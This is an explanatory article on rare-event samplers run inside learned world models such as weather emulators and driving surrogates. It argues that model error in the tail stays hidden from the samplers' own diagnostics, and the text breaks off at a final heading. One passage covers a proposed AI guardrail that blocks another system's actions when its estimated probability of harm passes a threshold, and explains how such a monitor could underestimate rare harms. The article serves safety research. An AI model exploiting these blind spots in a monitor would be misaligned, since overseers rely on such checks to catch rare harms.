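# Rare-event sampling in learned world models and the problem of model error in the tail

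## What are rare-event samplers, and why run them in a learned world model?

Some of the probabilities people most want to know are those of rare, extreme events, such as an insurer failing, a power grid going dark or two aircraft colliding. These are called tail probabilities. Records are usually too short to estimate them by counting past events, so people build a simulation of the system that includes randomness, run it many times and count how often the event occurs.

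Counting how often an event occurs across simulation runs gives a poor estimate of its probability when nearly every run ends without the event. A rare-event sampler makes the simulation reach the event often, then corrects the estimate for having done so. These methods are decades old, but the simulator, which used to be a program built on known physics, is now often a learned world model, which is fitted to data and predicts how a system's state evolves. Weather researchers call such a model an emulator, and engineers call it a surrogate.

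One example of a learned world model is the weather emulator SDL-WXFormer. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how often Atlantic disturbances grow into hurricanes. The state consists of wind, temperature and humidity at 16 heights, plus seven surface quantities, at every point of a one-degree grid. The network takes the present state and some fresh random noise, and returns the state six hours later. Sixty steps, each starting from the output of the one before, make a 15-day forecast. The network was trained on the years 1979 to 2021 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Because the noise is new at every step, two runs from the same state drift apart. Each run is one possible history, or path, and takes about 14 seconds on a single graphics chip.

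### What plain simulation costs

For the moment, take the simulator to be a perfect copy of the system, so that the event has the same probability $p$ in both. Run $N$ independent paths and let the estimate be the fraction that reach the event. Each path is a coin toss with chance $p$, so the variance of that fraction is $p(1-p)/N$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

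$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The product $Np$ is the expected number of hits, so an estimate with a 10% error requires about a hundred hits. For $p = 10^{-6}$, that means $10^8$ runs. SDL-WXFormer takes 14 seconds per run, so a single starting state would require about 400,000 chip-hours, or about 46 years on one chip. If $N$ is much smaller than $1/p$, the most likely outcome is no hits and an estimate of zero.

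Engineers who test automated vehicles face much smaller probabilities. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, put some safety-critical failures as low as $10^{-9}$, which would take $10^{11}$ runs to estimate by counting failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give a more extreme example. If a car's obstacle detector is right 99% of the time, and the car crashes only when the detector misses an obstacle in twenty images in a row, the chance of a crash is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to estimate by counting crashes.

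### Importance sampling

Importance sampling loads the dice. Write $f(x)$ for the probability density of a path $x$ in the simulator as built, and choose another density $g(x)$ under which the event is common. Draw the paths from $g$, and count each one that reaches the event as $f(x)/g(x)$ instead of as 1:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

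Here $\mathbf{1}_A(x)$ equals 1 if the path reaches the event $A$ and 0 otherwise, and the ratio $f/g$ is the weight. If $g$ makes a path a thousand times more likely than it was in the original simulator, each sample of that path has a weight of 1/1000. These effects cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as $g$ can produce every path by which the original simulator could reach $A$.

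In a step-by-step simulation, the sampler usually loads the random disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The density of a path is then a long product, with one factor at each step for the disturbance and one for the transition that follows it. Corso and colleagues show that the transition factors are the same in $f$ and $g$ and cancel in the ratio, so the weight depends only on how far the disturbances were loaded. We can therefore compute the weight without writing down the transition probabilities of a complicated simulator.

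How well the method works depends almost entirely on $g$. Owen's lectures *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Plain simulation produced 2 such overruns in 10,000 tries, about six times too many. Owen first tried importance sampling with every task made four times longer on average. This produced overruns, but a single draw carried 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size of the 10,000 draws was about five. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 draws, it gave an estimated probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$ with a standard error near 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than plain simulation would have had.

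There is a best possible choice of $g$:

$$g^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_A(x)\,f(x)}{p}$$

$g^*$ is the original distribution conditioned on the event. It produces only paths that reach the event, in the same proportions as the simulator. Every weight then equals $p$, so the variance is zero and one draw would give $p$ exactly. But Owen calls this distribution "perfect, but unattainable". Its formula contains $p$, which is the unknown we are trying to estimate, and drawing from it would require knowing in advance which paths reach the event.

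In practice, people approach it in stages. They run a batch, keep the paths that came nearest to the event, refit $g$ to those, move the threshold closer to the event and repeat. This can go wrong with little sign of it. In one of Owen's examples, the event is that the larger of two independent random numbers exceeds 6, which can happen in two equally likely ways. The adaptive sampler drifted towards one of them and returned about half the true probability.

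The braking experiment by Innes and Ramamoorthy produced a far larger discrepancy. With a simple hand-made $g$, 77 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimated crash probability was $2.6\times10^{-48}$, with a standard error less than a fifth of the estimate. Their adaptive sampler gave an estimate of $5\times10^{-15}$ in the same simulator. The crashes found with the hand-made $g$ mostly followed paths so improbable that they contribute almost nothing to the true crash probability. A small standard error is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate even for the simulator, unless there is reason to think that $g$ covers the likely ways of failing.

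### Splitting

Splitting keeps the model's original probabilities and selects which simulated trajectories to continue. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Its main use has been in nuclear physics, where it estimates how much radiation gets through a shield.

The method needs a score function, a number that ranks how close a path is to the event, and a ladder of levels on that score. Schreck and colleagues score a disturbance by its lowest sea-level pressure. Pressure above 1008 hectopascals counts as calm. The levels are 1000, 987.2, 984.7, 981.2 and finally 975, which counts as the event if the storm is also of the warm-cored, tropical kind. In its basic form the procedure goes like this:

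1. Start $N$ paths and run each until it either reaches the first level or falls back to calm. The fraction that succeed estimates $p_1$.
2. Save the state of each successful path at the moment of crossing. Draw $N$ new starting points from the saved states, copying them as needed, and run each until it reaches the second level or falls back. The fraction that succeed estimates $p_2$, the chance of reaching level two given level one.
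3. Carry on to the last level and multiply the fractions.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the product of the fractions is an unbiased estimate of $p = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m$, even though the later fractions depend on the earlier ones. Schreck and colleagues use a variant, forward flux sampling, in which the first factor is the number of crossings of the first level per unit of simulated time, so the result is a rate rather than a probability. Both methods need copies of the same state to diverge, and the emulator's noise makes them do so. In a deterministic emulator, all copies of a state would follow the same trajectory, and every fraction would be zero or one.

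Rare-event samplers replace the estimate of one very small probability with estimates of several larger ones. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025), which applies the idea to extremes of heat and rain in a climate model, describes an extreme as a chain of moderate anomalies. L'Ecuyer and colleagues calculate the gain for $p = 10^{-20}$, using twenty levels, each reached from the one before with probability 1/10, and a thousand paths per level. The variance is about $1.8\times10^{-41}$, which gives a relative error of roughly 0.4. A thousand plain runs would have a relative error in the hundreds of millions. L'Ecuyer and colleagues offer the calculation only as an order of magnitude. It treats the stages as independent, which they are not, since later paths may all descend from a few early ones.

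Choosing good levels in advance takes trial runs. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses them during the simulation instead. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) apply it to a simulated lane change in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. At each stage, they discard the $K$ of the $N$ paths that stayed farthest from a violation. They replace each discarded path with a copy of a surviving path up to the moment it crossed the new threshold, then simulate the rest afresh. Each stage multiplies the probability estimate by $(N-K)/N$.

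In *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, Dean and Dupuis (2007) point out that no path in splitting can weigh more than one. This is a clear advantage over importance sampling, where weights have no upper limit and one extreme draw can outweigh all the rest. They also warn that both methods "can produce inaccurate and misleading results" if badly designed. In splitting, the danger is a score function that gives high scores to paths that look close to the event but never reach it, because computation then goes into copying those paths.

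### Why a learned model, and what it adds to the error

People usually sample in a learned model because it is fast, and even a good sampler needs many runs. Schreck and colleagues needed on the order of 10,000 paths for each of 98 starting states, which took about 2,450 chip-hours in all. They judged that the same experiment would take too much computation in a physics-based weather model.

The other reason is that some systems have no adequate simulator. Driving simulators get the physics of a car right but cannot render camera images close enough to real ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore trained a surrogate on the recorded results of a real detector. The surrogate uses information such as an obstacle's position, its type and how much of it is hidden to predict the chance that the detector will see it. They say the crash estimate will be useful if the surrogate and the detector make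 the same errors in every state, but that condition is hard to meet with a model fitted to a finite set of photographs.

So the assumption of a perfect copy has to go. The event now has two probabilities, $p$ in the real system and $\hat{p}$ ("p-hat") in the learned world model. Everything above about cost and unbiasedness concerns whichever simulator is running, and so holds for $\hat{p}$. Write $\hat{p}_N$ for the estimate from $N$ paths. Then

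$$\hat{p}_N - p = (\hat{p}_N - \hat{p}) + (\hat{p} - p)$$

The first bracket is sampling error and the second is model error. $N$ appears only in the first. Suppose $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and $\hat{p}$ is $10^{-6}$. An excellent sampler will give $10^{-6}$, plus or minus 10%, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred. Ten times as many runs will shrink the margin to about 3%, but the estimate will still be centered on $10^{-6}$.

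The samplers' corrections do not affect the second bracket. An importance weight corrects only for drawing the disturbances from a biased distribution. The transition rule cancels out, so the weight is the same whether the rule is right or wrong. Splitting multiplies fractions that all come from the model's own transitions, so it does not correct errors in them either.

The gap could be large in the example of the twenty missed images, because the figure of $10^{-40}$ assumes that the misses are independent. If a low sun blinds the camera for a full second at the wrong moment on one drive in a million, the crash probability is at least $10^{-6}$, and a surrogate with no variable for glare cannot represent this. Innes and Ramamoorthy concede that their labels leave out time of day, weather and road reflections.

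Checks made inside the model have the same limitation. Schreck and colleagues compared the event rates they estimated by splitting with direct counts in the same emulator, which is a sensible test of the sampler. But the emulator holds sea-surface temperature fixed during a run, and they note that the comparison cannot detect faults of this kind if the faults shift both estimates in the same direction. Only outside evidence about the real system can reveal such faults, and that evidence is scarcest for events that hardly appear in the training record.

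This matters for AI safety because some researchers want to use learned world models to restrain other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that turns those theories into probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the estimate passes a threshold. The harms that matter most are rare, so the threshold would have to be low and the estimate accurate at very small probabilities. In small simulated tests in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an agent behind one such guardrail never died at strict thresholds and died often at looser ones. The inference machine is a neural network, not a rare-event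 sampler, but it could in principle learn entirely from data simulated in the world model. A one-in-a-million harm would then appear about once in a million simulated histories unless something steered the simulation towards it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the proposal, makes much the same distinction as the identity above. Its safety guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, not to the truth. The paper treats whether those data contain enough to recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question, "not settled by our theorems".

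## Why does the sampler end up where the model has seen least?

The gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p$ should be worse for rare events than for common ones because people fit learned world models to records of ordinary operation. An event of probability $p$ turns up about $np$ times in $n$ recorded paths. With $n = 10^5$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, that is 0.1 times, so there is a 90% chance that the record holds no example. A good sampler run on the fitted model spends nearly all its computation on paths that reach this event or come close to it.

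Training also does little to correct the model's errors on such paths. The usual objective is an average error over the data, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the event makes up one example in a million and the model's error on it is a thousand times its typical error, the average rises by only 0.1%. Common measures of fit have the same weakness. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025), which presents a climate emulator, checks the extremes separately because they carry so little probability that the earth mover's distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, barely changes when they are wrong. Sometimes the data contain no examples of the event. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) deals with systems whose extremes may be "entirely absent from the available data", and describes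 the performance of standard methods in that setting as understudied.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, make the mismatch precise for importance sampling with a surrogate. Write $e(x)$ for the surrogate's error on input $x$. Ordinary training keeps down the first of these averages, but the bias in the estimate depends on the second:

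$$\int e(x)^2 f(x)\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int e(x)^2 g(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the original distribution and $g$ is the sampler's. As the sampler improves, $g$ concentrates more on the event, and we can infer less about the average under $g$ from the average under $f$.

A splitting example shows how this affects an estimate. Suppose a path must cross six levels to reach the event, and each crossing has probability 0.1 in the real system, so $p = 10^{-6}$. The model gives the correct probabilities for the first three crossings but overestimates the last three. The record contains 100,000 real paths, and the sampler starts 10,000 simulated paths at each stage.

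| Stage | True probability | Model's probability | Recorded paths starting the stage | Simulated paths starting the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10,000 |

The model's probabilities multiply to $\hat{p} = 9\times10^{-6}$, nine times the true value. The recorded paths give little chance of detecting this error. At stage 4, about 10 of the 100 recorded paths should get through, give or take 3, and the model would predict 15. Stage 6 has only one recorded path, which is not enough to tell a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.3. The sampler launches 10,000 paths from there and reports the result with a relative error of about 6%.

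No single stage is off by more than a factor of three, and the simulated paths may all look plausible. The real system could take any of them, but the model generates them too often. The total is so far off because all three errors are overestimates. Errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled.

### Spurious events

A model can also reach the event by a path that the real system would never take. Suppose again that the real event has $p = 10^{-6}$, and that the model reproduces it exactly. The model also has a fault that leads to the event by an impossible route, once in every 100,000 runs. Then

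$$\hat{p} = 10^{-6} + 10^{-5} = 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

A correct sampler finds routes in the same proportions as the model produces them, so about 91% of what it finds is spurious. In importance sampling, the spurious paths carry 91% of the weight, however many there are. Yet the model would look excellent in ordinary use, because a tester who ran it 100,000 times would see the spurious route once on average, and would have a 37% chance of not seeing it at all.

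The fault is serious because the event is rare. If the event has probability $p$ and the spurious route has probability $\varepsilon$, the spurious route's share of the finds is $\varepsilon/(p+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that share is 0.1% for $p = 10^{-2}$, 9% for $p = 10^{-4}$ and 99.9% for $p = 10^{-8}$.

This problem is well known to chemists and materials scientists who use learned interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and so supply the forces that move the atoms in a simulation. These models can have "holes", where atoms sit impossibly close together and the model assigns them far too low an energy. Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay (2025), in *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building*, found holes while building a potential for magnesium. They used nested sampling, a relative of splitting, which starts with many random arrangements,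 repeatedly discards the one with the highest energy (strictly, the highest enthalpy), and replaces it with an altered copy of a survivor. Simulations that stay near equilibrium can miss holes entirely, but nested sampling is very good at finding them. Once it finds one, it keeps those arrangements over all the others because their energy is so low, and they dominate the rest of the run.

Such faults seem to be common. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) reports unphysical low-energy structures in every learned potential it tested. The same search with a conventional quantum-chemical method found none, so the learned models are the likely cause. *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022) attributes holes to a lack of data in some regions. It also describes a proposal to look for them with diffusion Monte Carlo, another method that removes some simulated copies and multiplies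 others.

But a hole does not always spoil the estimate. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), an energy minimizer fell into holes in a learned potential for lead, while nested sampling never entered them. The holes must therefore have occupied too little volume to affect the properties being calculated. An optimizer ignores how improbable a route is, so it can end up in holes that a sampler would give almost no weight. For a sampler, a spurious route matters when its probability is appreciable compared with the event's probability $p$, so when the event is very rare, even a very improbable route can distort the estimate.

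People can sometimes filter out spurious events if they know what to look for. Schreck and colleagues found that errors in the terrain data created false pressure minima, which their hurricane count could include. They added a screen that rejects both these minima and real non-tropical storms. At the last pressure level, it rejected about 43% of candidates overall and up to 93% in the conditions least favourable to hurricanes, so without it many of the events counted would not have been hurricanes. It is unclear how many of the rejected candidates were spurious, because the counts do not separate artefacts from real storms.

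### Missed routes

The opposite fault occurs when the model gives almost no probability to a route that exists in the real system. Suppose such a route accounts for three quarters of the real event's probability, which is still $10^{-6}$ in total. Then $\hat{p}$ is $2.5\times10^{-7}$, and a good sampler will report that figure with a small sampling error. This fault is harder to detect than a spurious route, which produces paths an engineer can examine. Here, an engineer could inspect a thousand sampled paths without finding anything wrong, because they are all genuine and the problem is that others are missing.

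Importance sampling cannot make up for the missing route either. The route may be missing because the model gives the necessary disturbances almost no probability, as when a learned model of pedestrians never has one run into the road. Importance sampling can draw those disturbances often, but the $f$ in the weight $f/g$ is the model's own density, so they still contribute almost nothing to the estimate. If the fault is in the transition rule, for instance when a surrogate for a camera has no variable for glare, no choice of disturbances will produce the route.

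A milder form of this probably occurred in an experiment by Gao and Karniadakis. Their test problem has four separate failure regions and a true failure probability of $1.21\times10^{-6}$. In one version, they improved the surrogate with extra data at randomly chosen points, which left parts of the failure boundary badly fitted. The average estimate over 50 repetitions was $7.6\times10^{-7}$, more than a third too low.

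A model can have both faults, and their errors can cancel. If the model in the example also had a spurious route of probability $7.5\times10^{-7}$, then $\hat{p}$ would equal $p$ exactly, although three quarters of the simulated events would be impossible and three quarters of the real ones would be missing. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the model reproduces the real routes to the event, which matters to anyone who uses the simulated paths to decide what to fix.

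### What the sampler adds, and what its diagnostics measure

A correct rare-event sampler does not increase the bias caused by a learned model's errors. Plain simulation in the same model would give the same wrong estimate if run for long enough.

The sampler makes the wrong number appear sooner and look more certain. With the model that has the spurious route, ten thousand plain runs would most likely produce no events, and the standard conclusion would be a probability below about $3\times10^{-4}$, with 95% confidence. That bound is loose, but it also holds for the real system. A splitting run with five well-placed levels and 2,000 paths at each would give about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, with a relative error near 15%, which puts the true value of $10^{-6}$ six standard errors away. Both methods use the same model, but plain simulation is too imprecise to show the model's error.

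In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Their learned model is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. Their sampler steers those steps towards the event, tracks the weights and copies the most promising samples. They prove that its expected estimate equals that of plain simulation in the same model, however badly it steers. They then trained a network on a two-dimensional distribution with a known formula, and estimated the probability that one coordinate exceeds a threshold. Training used about 164 million exact draws, so one can work out roughly how many lay beyond each threshold.

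| True probability | Training draws beyond the threshold | Model's probability ÷ true probability | Sampler's estimate ÷ model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.9\times10^{-3}$ | 1,100,000 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 210,000 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| $1.6\times10^{-4}$ | 27,000 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | 2,300 | 1.23 | 0.97 |

The model's error grows steadily as the event gets rarer, while the sampler's estimate stays within 4% of the model's throughout. At the rarest threshold, the sampler's average over 24 runs was about 19% above the true probability, with a standard error of under 2%. Subedi and colleagues write that "Neither bias is an error of the estimator", referring to the model's bias and a second bias that comes from taking finite steps. This example is a mild case, because the problem has only two dimensions and the training set contained thousands of examples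 of the rarest event. A model of weather or traffic has far more dimensions, and its training set may contain no examples of the event.

The usual diagnostics could not have revealed the 19%. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of draw $i$. The weights come from the model and the sampler, and nothing from the real system enters the formula. Subedi and colleagues tracked this quantity for the learned model and for the exact distribution, and the curves were almost indistinguishable. The relative error is no more helpful, since it measures how much repeated estimates scatter around $\hat{p}$. It can even improve when the model is wrong. In the six-level example, the same number of paths would give a relative error of about 7% in a perfect model and 6% in the faulty one, because the faulty model makes the last levels easier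 to cross.

Comparing the sampler with plain simulation in the same model is a stricter test of the sampler, but like the hurricane check, it cannot detect model error. Subedi and colleagues compared their sampler with 216 million plain draws from the learned model, but they could see the model's error only because they also had the exact formula.

Simulators built on known physics are open to the same objection. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) estimates return periods of up to 50,000 years in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, from an ensemble of only 400 runs. It does not settle how faithfully PlaSim's extremes represent the real world. It uses a learned emulator more safely, to help choose which runs to continue. Errors in the emulator make the search less efficient but don't change PlaSim's own probabilities.

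### Routes that an adaptive sampler can lose

A correct sampler adds no bias on average over many repetitions. With a limited number of samples, however, an adaptive sampler can settle on one route and miss others that the model contains, as happened in Owen's example with two equally likely ways to exceed a threshold. It can also miss the more likely route.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple case in which the event is that a standard normal variable lies above 4 or below −3. The lower route is about 43 times as likely as the upper one. If the sampler has settled on the upper route and draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, it will land below −3 about once in 800 billion draws, and any such draw will have a weight of at least 480 million. These rare draws make the estimate unbiased, but in practice nobody will see one.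 Ten thousand draws will give about $3.2\times10^{-5}$, with an estimated relative error near 2%, when the true answer is $1.4\times10^{-3}$. Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the estimate settles on the probability of the route the sampler has found, with an estimated error that looks acceptable. Dean and Dupuis likewise warn that instability in importance sampling may not show until someone has generated massive amounts of data.

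Arief and colleagues built an example in which the score function leads the sampler to the wrong route. The event is that a random point in the plane lands in either of two circles. The larger circle is also nearer to the centre of the distribution, so it accounts for most of the probability. But the score divides the distance to the smaller circle by 100, so a point one unit outside the small circle gets the same score as a point a hundredth of a unit outside the large one. At each stage, the sampler keeps points around the small circle and loses those approaching the large one. Both adaptive importance sampling and adaptive multilevel splitting significantly underestimated the probability of the event.

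In a learned model, the route that dominates the sample may be spurious. Suppose a splitting run on the model with the 91% fault returns a thousand finds, a hundred from each of ten early paths. If each early path had an independent 1-in-11 chance of being on the genuine route, there is a 39% chance that none of the thousand finds is genuine. The finds would differ a lot in their late stages, so someone reading them might not realise that the sample was effectively ten.

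More computation can fix this part of the problem. Restarting the sampler with fresh random numbers or a different score function may recover a route that the search lost. For some models, an exhaustive search is possible. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for certain neural networks with normally distributed inputs. It finds the most likely input that triggers the event, excludes the region that input accounts for, and repeats until nothing is left. The sampler then draws around every input found this way, and the paper proves that the resulting sampler is efficient. But the search covers only the network's routes to the event. In one application, the network is trained to recognise the conditions that lead to a crash, and the paper calls the result an approximation to the crash probability because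 the network only approximates the real set of crash conditions.

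## How far can a small model error move a tail probability?

No search inside the model narrows the gap between $\hat{p}$ and $p$. A model can score very well on most measures of model quality and still give a tail probability that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

Let $P$ be the distribution of paths in the real system, $Q$ their distribution in the learned world model, and $A$ the event, so $p = P(A)$ and $\hat{p} = Q(A)$.

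### Total variation

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, so $|p - \hat{p}|$ is at most this distance.

For a model that runs step by step, the distance between whole paths follows from the error in a single step. Suppose that, from any state, the model's distribution for the next state is within total variation $e$ of the real one. Start with a path that follows the real rule throughout, and replace the real rule with the model's rule one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $e$. After $T$ replacements the path belongs entirely to the model, so

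$$|p - \hat{p}| \le Te$$

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) proves a bound of this kind with the same telescoping argument. With $e = 10^{-4}$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 0.01. That is useful for an event with probability 0.3 but useless for one with $p = 10^{-6}$, because the bound is ten thousand times larger than $p$. To guarantee $p = 10^{-6}$ to within 10%, $e$ would have to be $10^{-9}$.

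The bound can't be tightened much, because some models come very close to it. For example, a model could be perfect except that at every step it jumps straight to the accident with probability $10^{-4}$. Its one-step error would be $10^{-4}$, and its $\hat{p}$ over 100 steps would be about 0.00995. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for expected rewards, and cites a 2024 result by Lobel and Parr that the dependence on the horizon and the one-step error is tight. The 2026 paper's proof adds up the one-step errors along real paths, so a model can be completely wrong about the last stage before an accident and add almost nothing to the sum.

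### A Gaussian example

A single random number can stand in for a path. Suppose its true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the event occurs when the number exceeds a threshold. Two models of this distribution have standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.9.

| Threshold | True probability | Overstated by the 1.1 model | Understated by the 0.9 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.3\times10^{-2}$ | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
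| 3 | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |
| 4 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 4.4 times | 7.2 times |
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | 9.6 times | 21 times |
| 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | 25 times | 75 times |

The factor grows so quickly because the standard deviation $\sigma$ sits inside an exponent. For a threshold $t$ well out in the tail, the model's probability divided by the true one is roughly

$$\sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

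so the logarithm of the error grows with the square of the threshold.

Anyone who checked would notice the 10% error in this example, because a thousand observations determine a standard deviation to about 2%. An error of 2% would still overstate the chance of exceeding 5 by a factor of 1.7. But the check works because both distributions are normal, so data from the middle also determine the tail. Nothing similar constrains a neural network, which can match the data perfectly up to 4 and be wrong by any factor beyond that.

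### Average log loss

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the model's:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \int \log\frac{dP}{dQ}\,dP$$

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to fit a probabilistic model, reduces this divergence. It is about 0.0085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the 1.1 model and 0.012 for the 0.9 model. The two models therefore look about equally good by this measure, although the first overstates the far tail and the second understates it.

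A divergence of 0.0085 also allows much worse errors than those in the table. If an event has model probability $\hat{p} = 10^{-6}$, its true probability could be as high as $1.4\times10^{-3}$, 1,400 times larger, without the divergence exceeding 0.0085. Conversely, an event with true probability $p = 10^{-6}$ could have a model probability of 0.85%.

The divergence is an average over the data, so a rare event gets little weight, and the logarithm shrinks the error further. If a model makes a one-in-a-million event a thousand times too rare, the divergence rises by only about six millionths of a nat, which is too small to detect with any realistic test set.

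Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, proved a stronger result for the far tail. They considered all distributions within some Kullback-Leibler distance of a reference model. For commonly used reference models, this set typically includes distributions with infinite mean or variance, however small the distance. If the reference tail falls off as a power law, some distributions in the set have tails that fall only logarithmically.

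Choosing a different score does not solve the problem. Forecasters use proper scoring rules, such as log loss, which give the best average score to whoever reports the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, showed that under any proper scoring rule, two forecasts can have almost the same average score and very different tails. For example, replacing one millionth of a light-tailed distribution with a heavy-tailed one hardly changes the average score, but the resulting mixture has the heavy tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and proposes checking the tail separately, though this still requires observations from the tail.

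### A bound that does reach the tail

A useful bound has to penalise a model heavily for giving too little probability to something that really happens. The Rényi divergence does this. It has an adjustable order $a$, and for $a > 1$ it is

$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \int \left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{a} dQ$$

To get from this to a tail probability, write $r$ for the ratio $dP/dQ$. The true probability of the event is an average under the model, with each path weighted by $r$:

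$$P(A) = \int \mathbf{1}_A\, r \, dQ$$

Hölder's inequality bounds the integral of a product by a product of integrals. Applied with exponents $a$ and $a/(a-1)$, it gives

$$P(A) \le \left(\int r^a\,dQ\right)^{1/a}\left(\int \mathbf{1}_A\,dQ\right)^{(a-1)/a}$$

The second integral is $Q(A)$. By the definition of $D_a$, the first factor equals $\exp\left(\frac{a-1}{a}D_a\right)$. So

$$P(A) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{a-1}{a}\,D_a(P\,\|\,Q)\right) Q(A)^{(a-1)/a}$$

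*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) derives this bound for any event, and a matching lower bound that uses the divergence in the opposite direction.

The Rényi divergence is more sensitive than the Kullback-Leibler divergence to events whose probability the model underestimates. An event with true probability $p$ and model probability $\hat{p}$ adds about $p\log(p/\hat{p})$ to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which stays tiny unless $\hat{p}$ is extremely small. The same event adds $p^a/\hat{p}^{\,a-1}$ to the integral inside the Rényi divergence, and this term grows much faster as $\hat{p}$ falls. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) make the same point by noting that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only the mean of the log-ratio, whereas bounds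 on rare events need control of all its moments.

The bound depends strongly on the order of the divergence. Without the exponential factor, and with $\hat{p} = 10^{-6}$, the bound is $10^{-3}$ at order 2, $4\times10^{-6}$ at order 10, and $1.15\times10^{-6}$ at order 100. A low-order divergence is therefore not much use for rare events, even when it is very small. Blanchet and Murthy found the same dependence in the worst-case tails. If the model's tail falls as $x^{-4}$, the heaviest tail within a fixed order-2 divergence of the model falls as $x^{-2}$, and higher orders keep the tail closer to the model's.

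When the divergence is known, the bound can be tight. Atar and colleagues model a particle as Brownian motion with no drift and consider the probability that it rises above 4 within one unit of time. Under the model, this probability is $6.33\times10^{-5}$. Suppose the real particle has a drift that may vary with its position but never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. With the best choice of order, about 44, their formula limits the true probability to $9.8\times10^{-5}$. The exact value for a constant upward drift of 0.1 is $9.4\times10^{-5}$. The bound is this tight because the assumption limits the error in every state, including states the particle almost never visits.

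As the order goes to infinity, the bound becomes $P(A) \le M\,Q(A)$, where $M$ is the largest value of the ratio $r$. In a step-by-step model, if no transition is more than $1+\delta$ times as likely in reality as in the model, then $M$ is at most $(1+\delta)^T$. For $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and $T = 100$, the true probability exceeds the model's by at most about 1%, however rare the event. The total variation bound for the same $\delta$ and $T$ was ten thousand times too large to be useful. With a relative error of 5% per step, the true probability could be up to about 130 times the model's.

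### Why too wide is safer than too narrow

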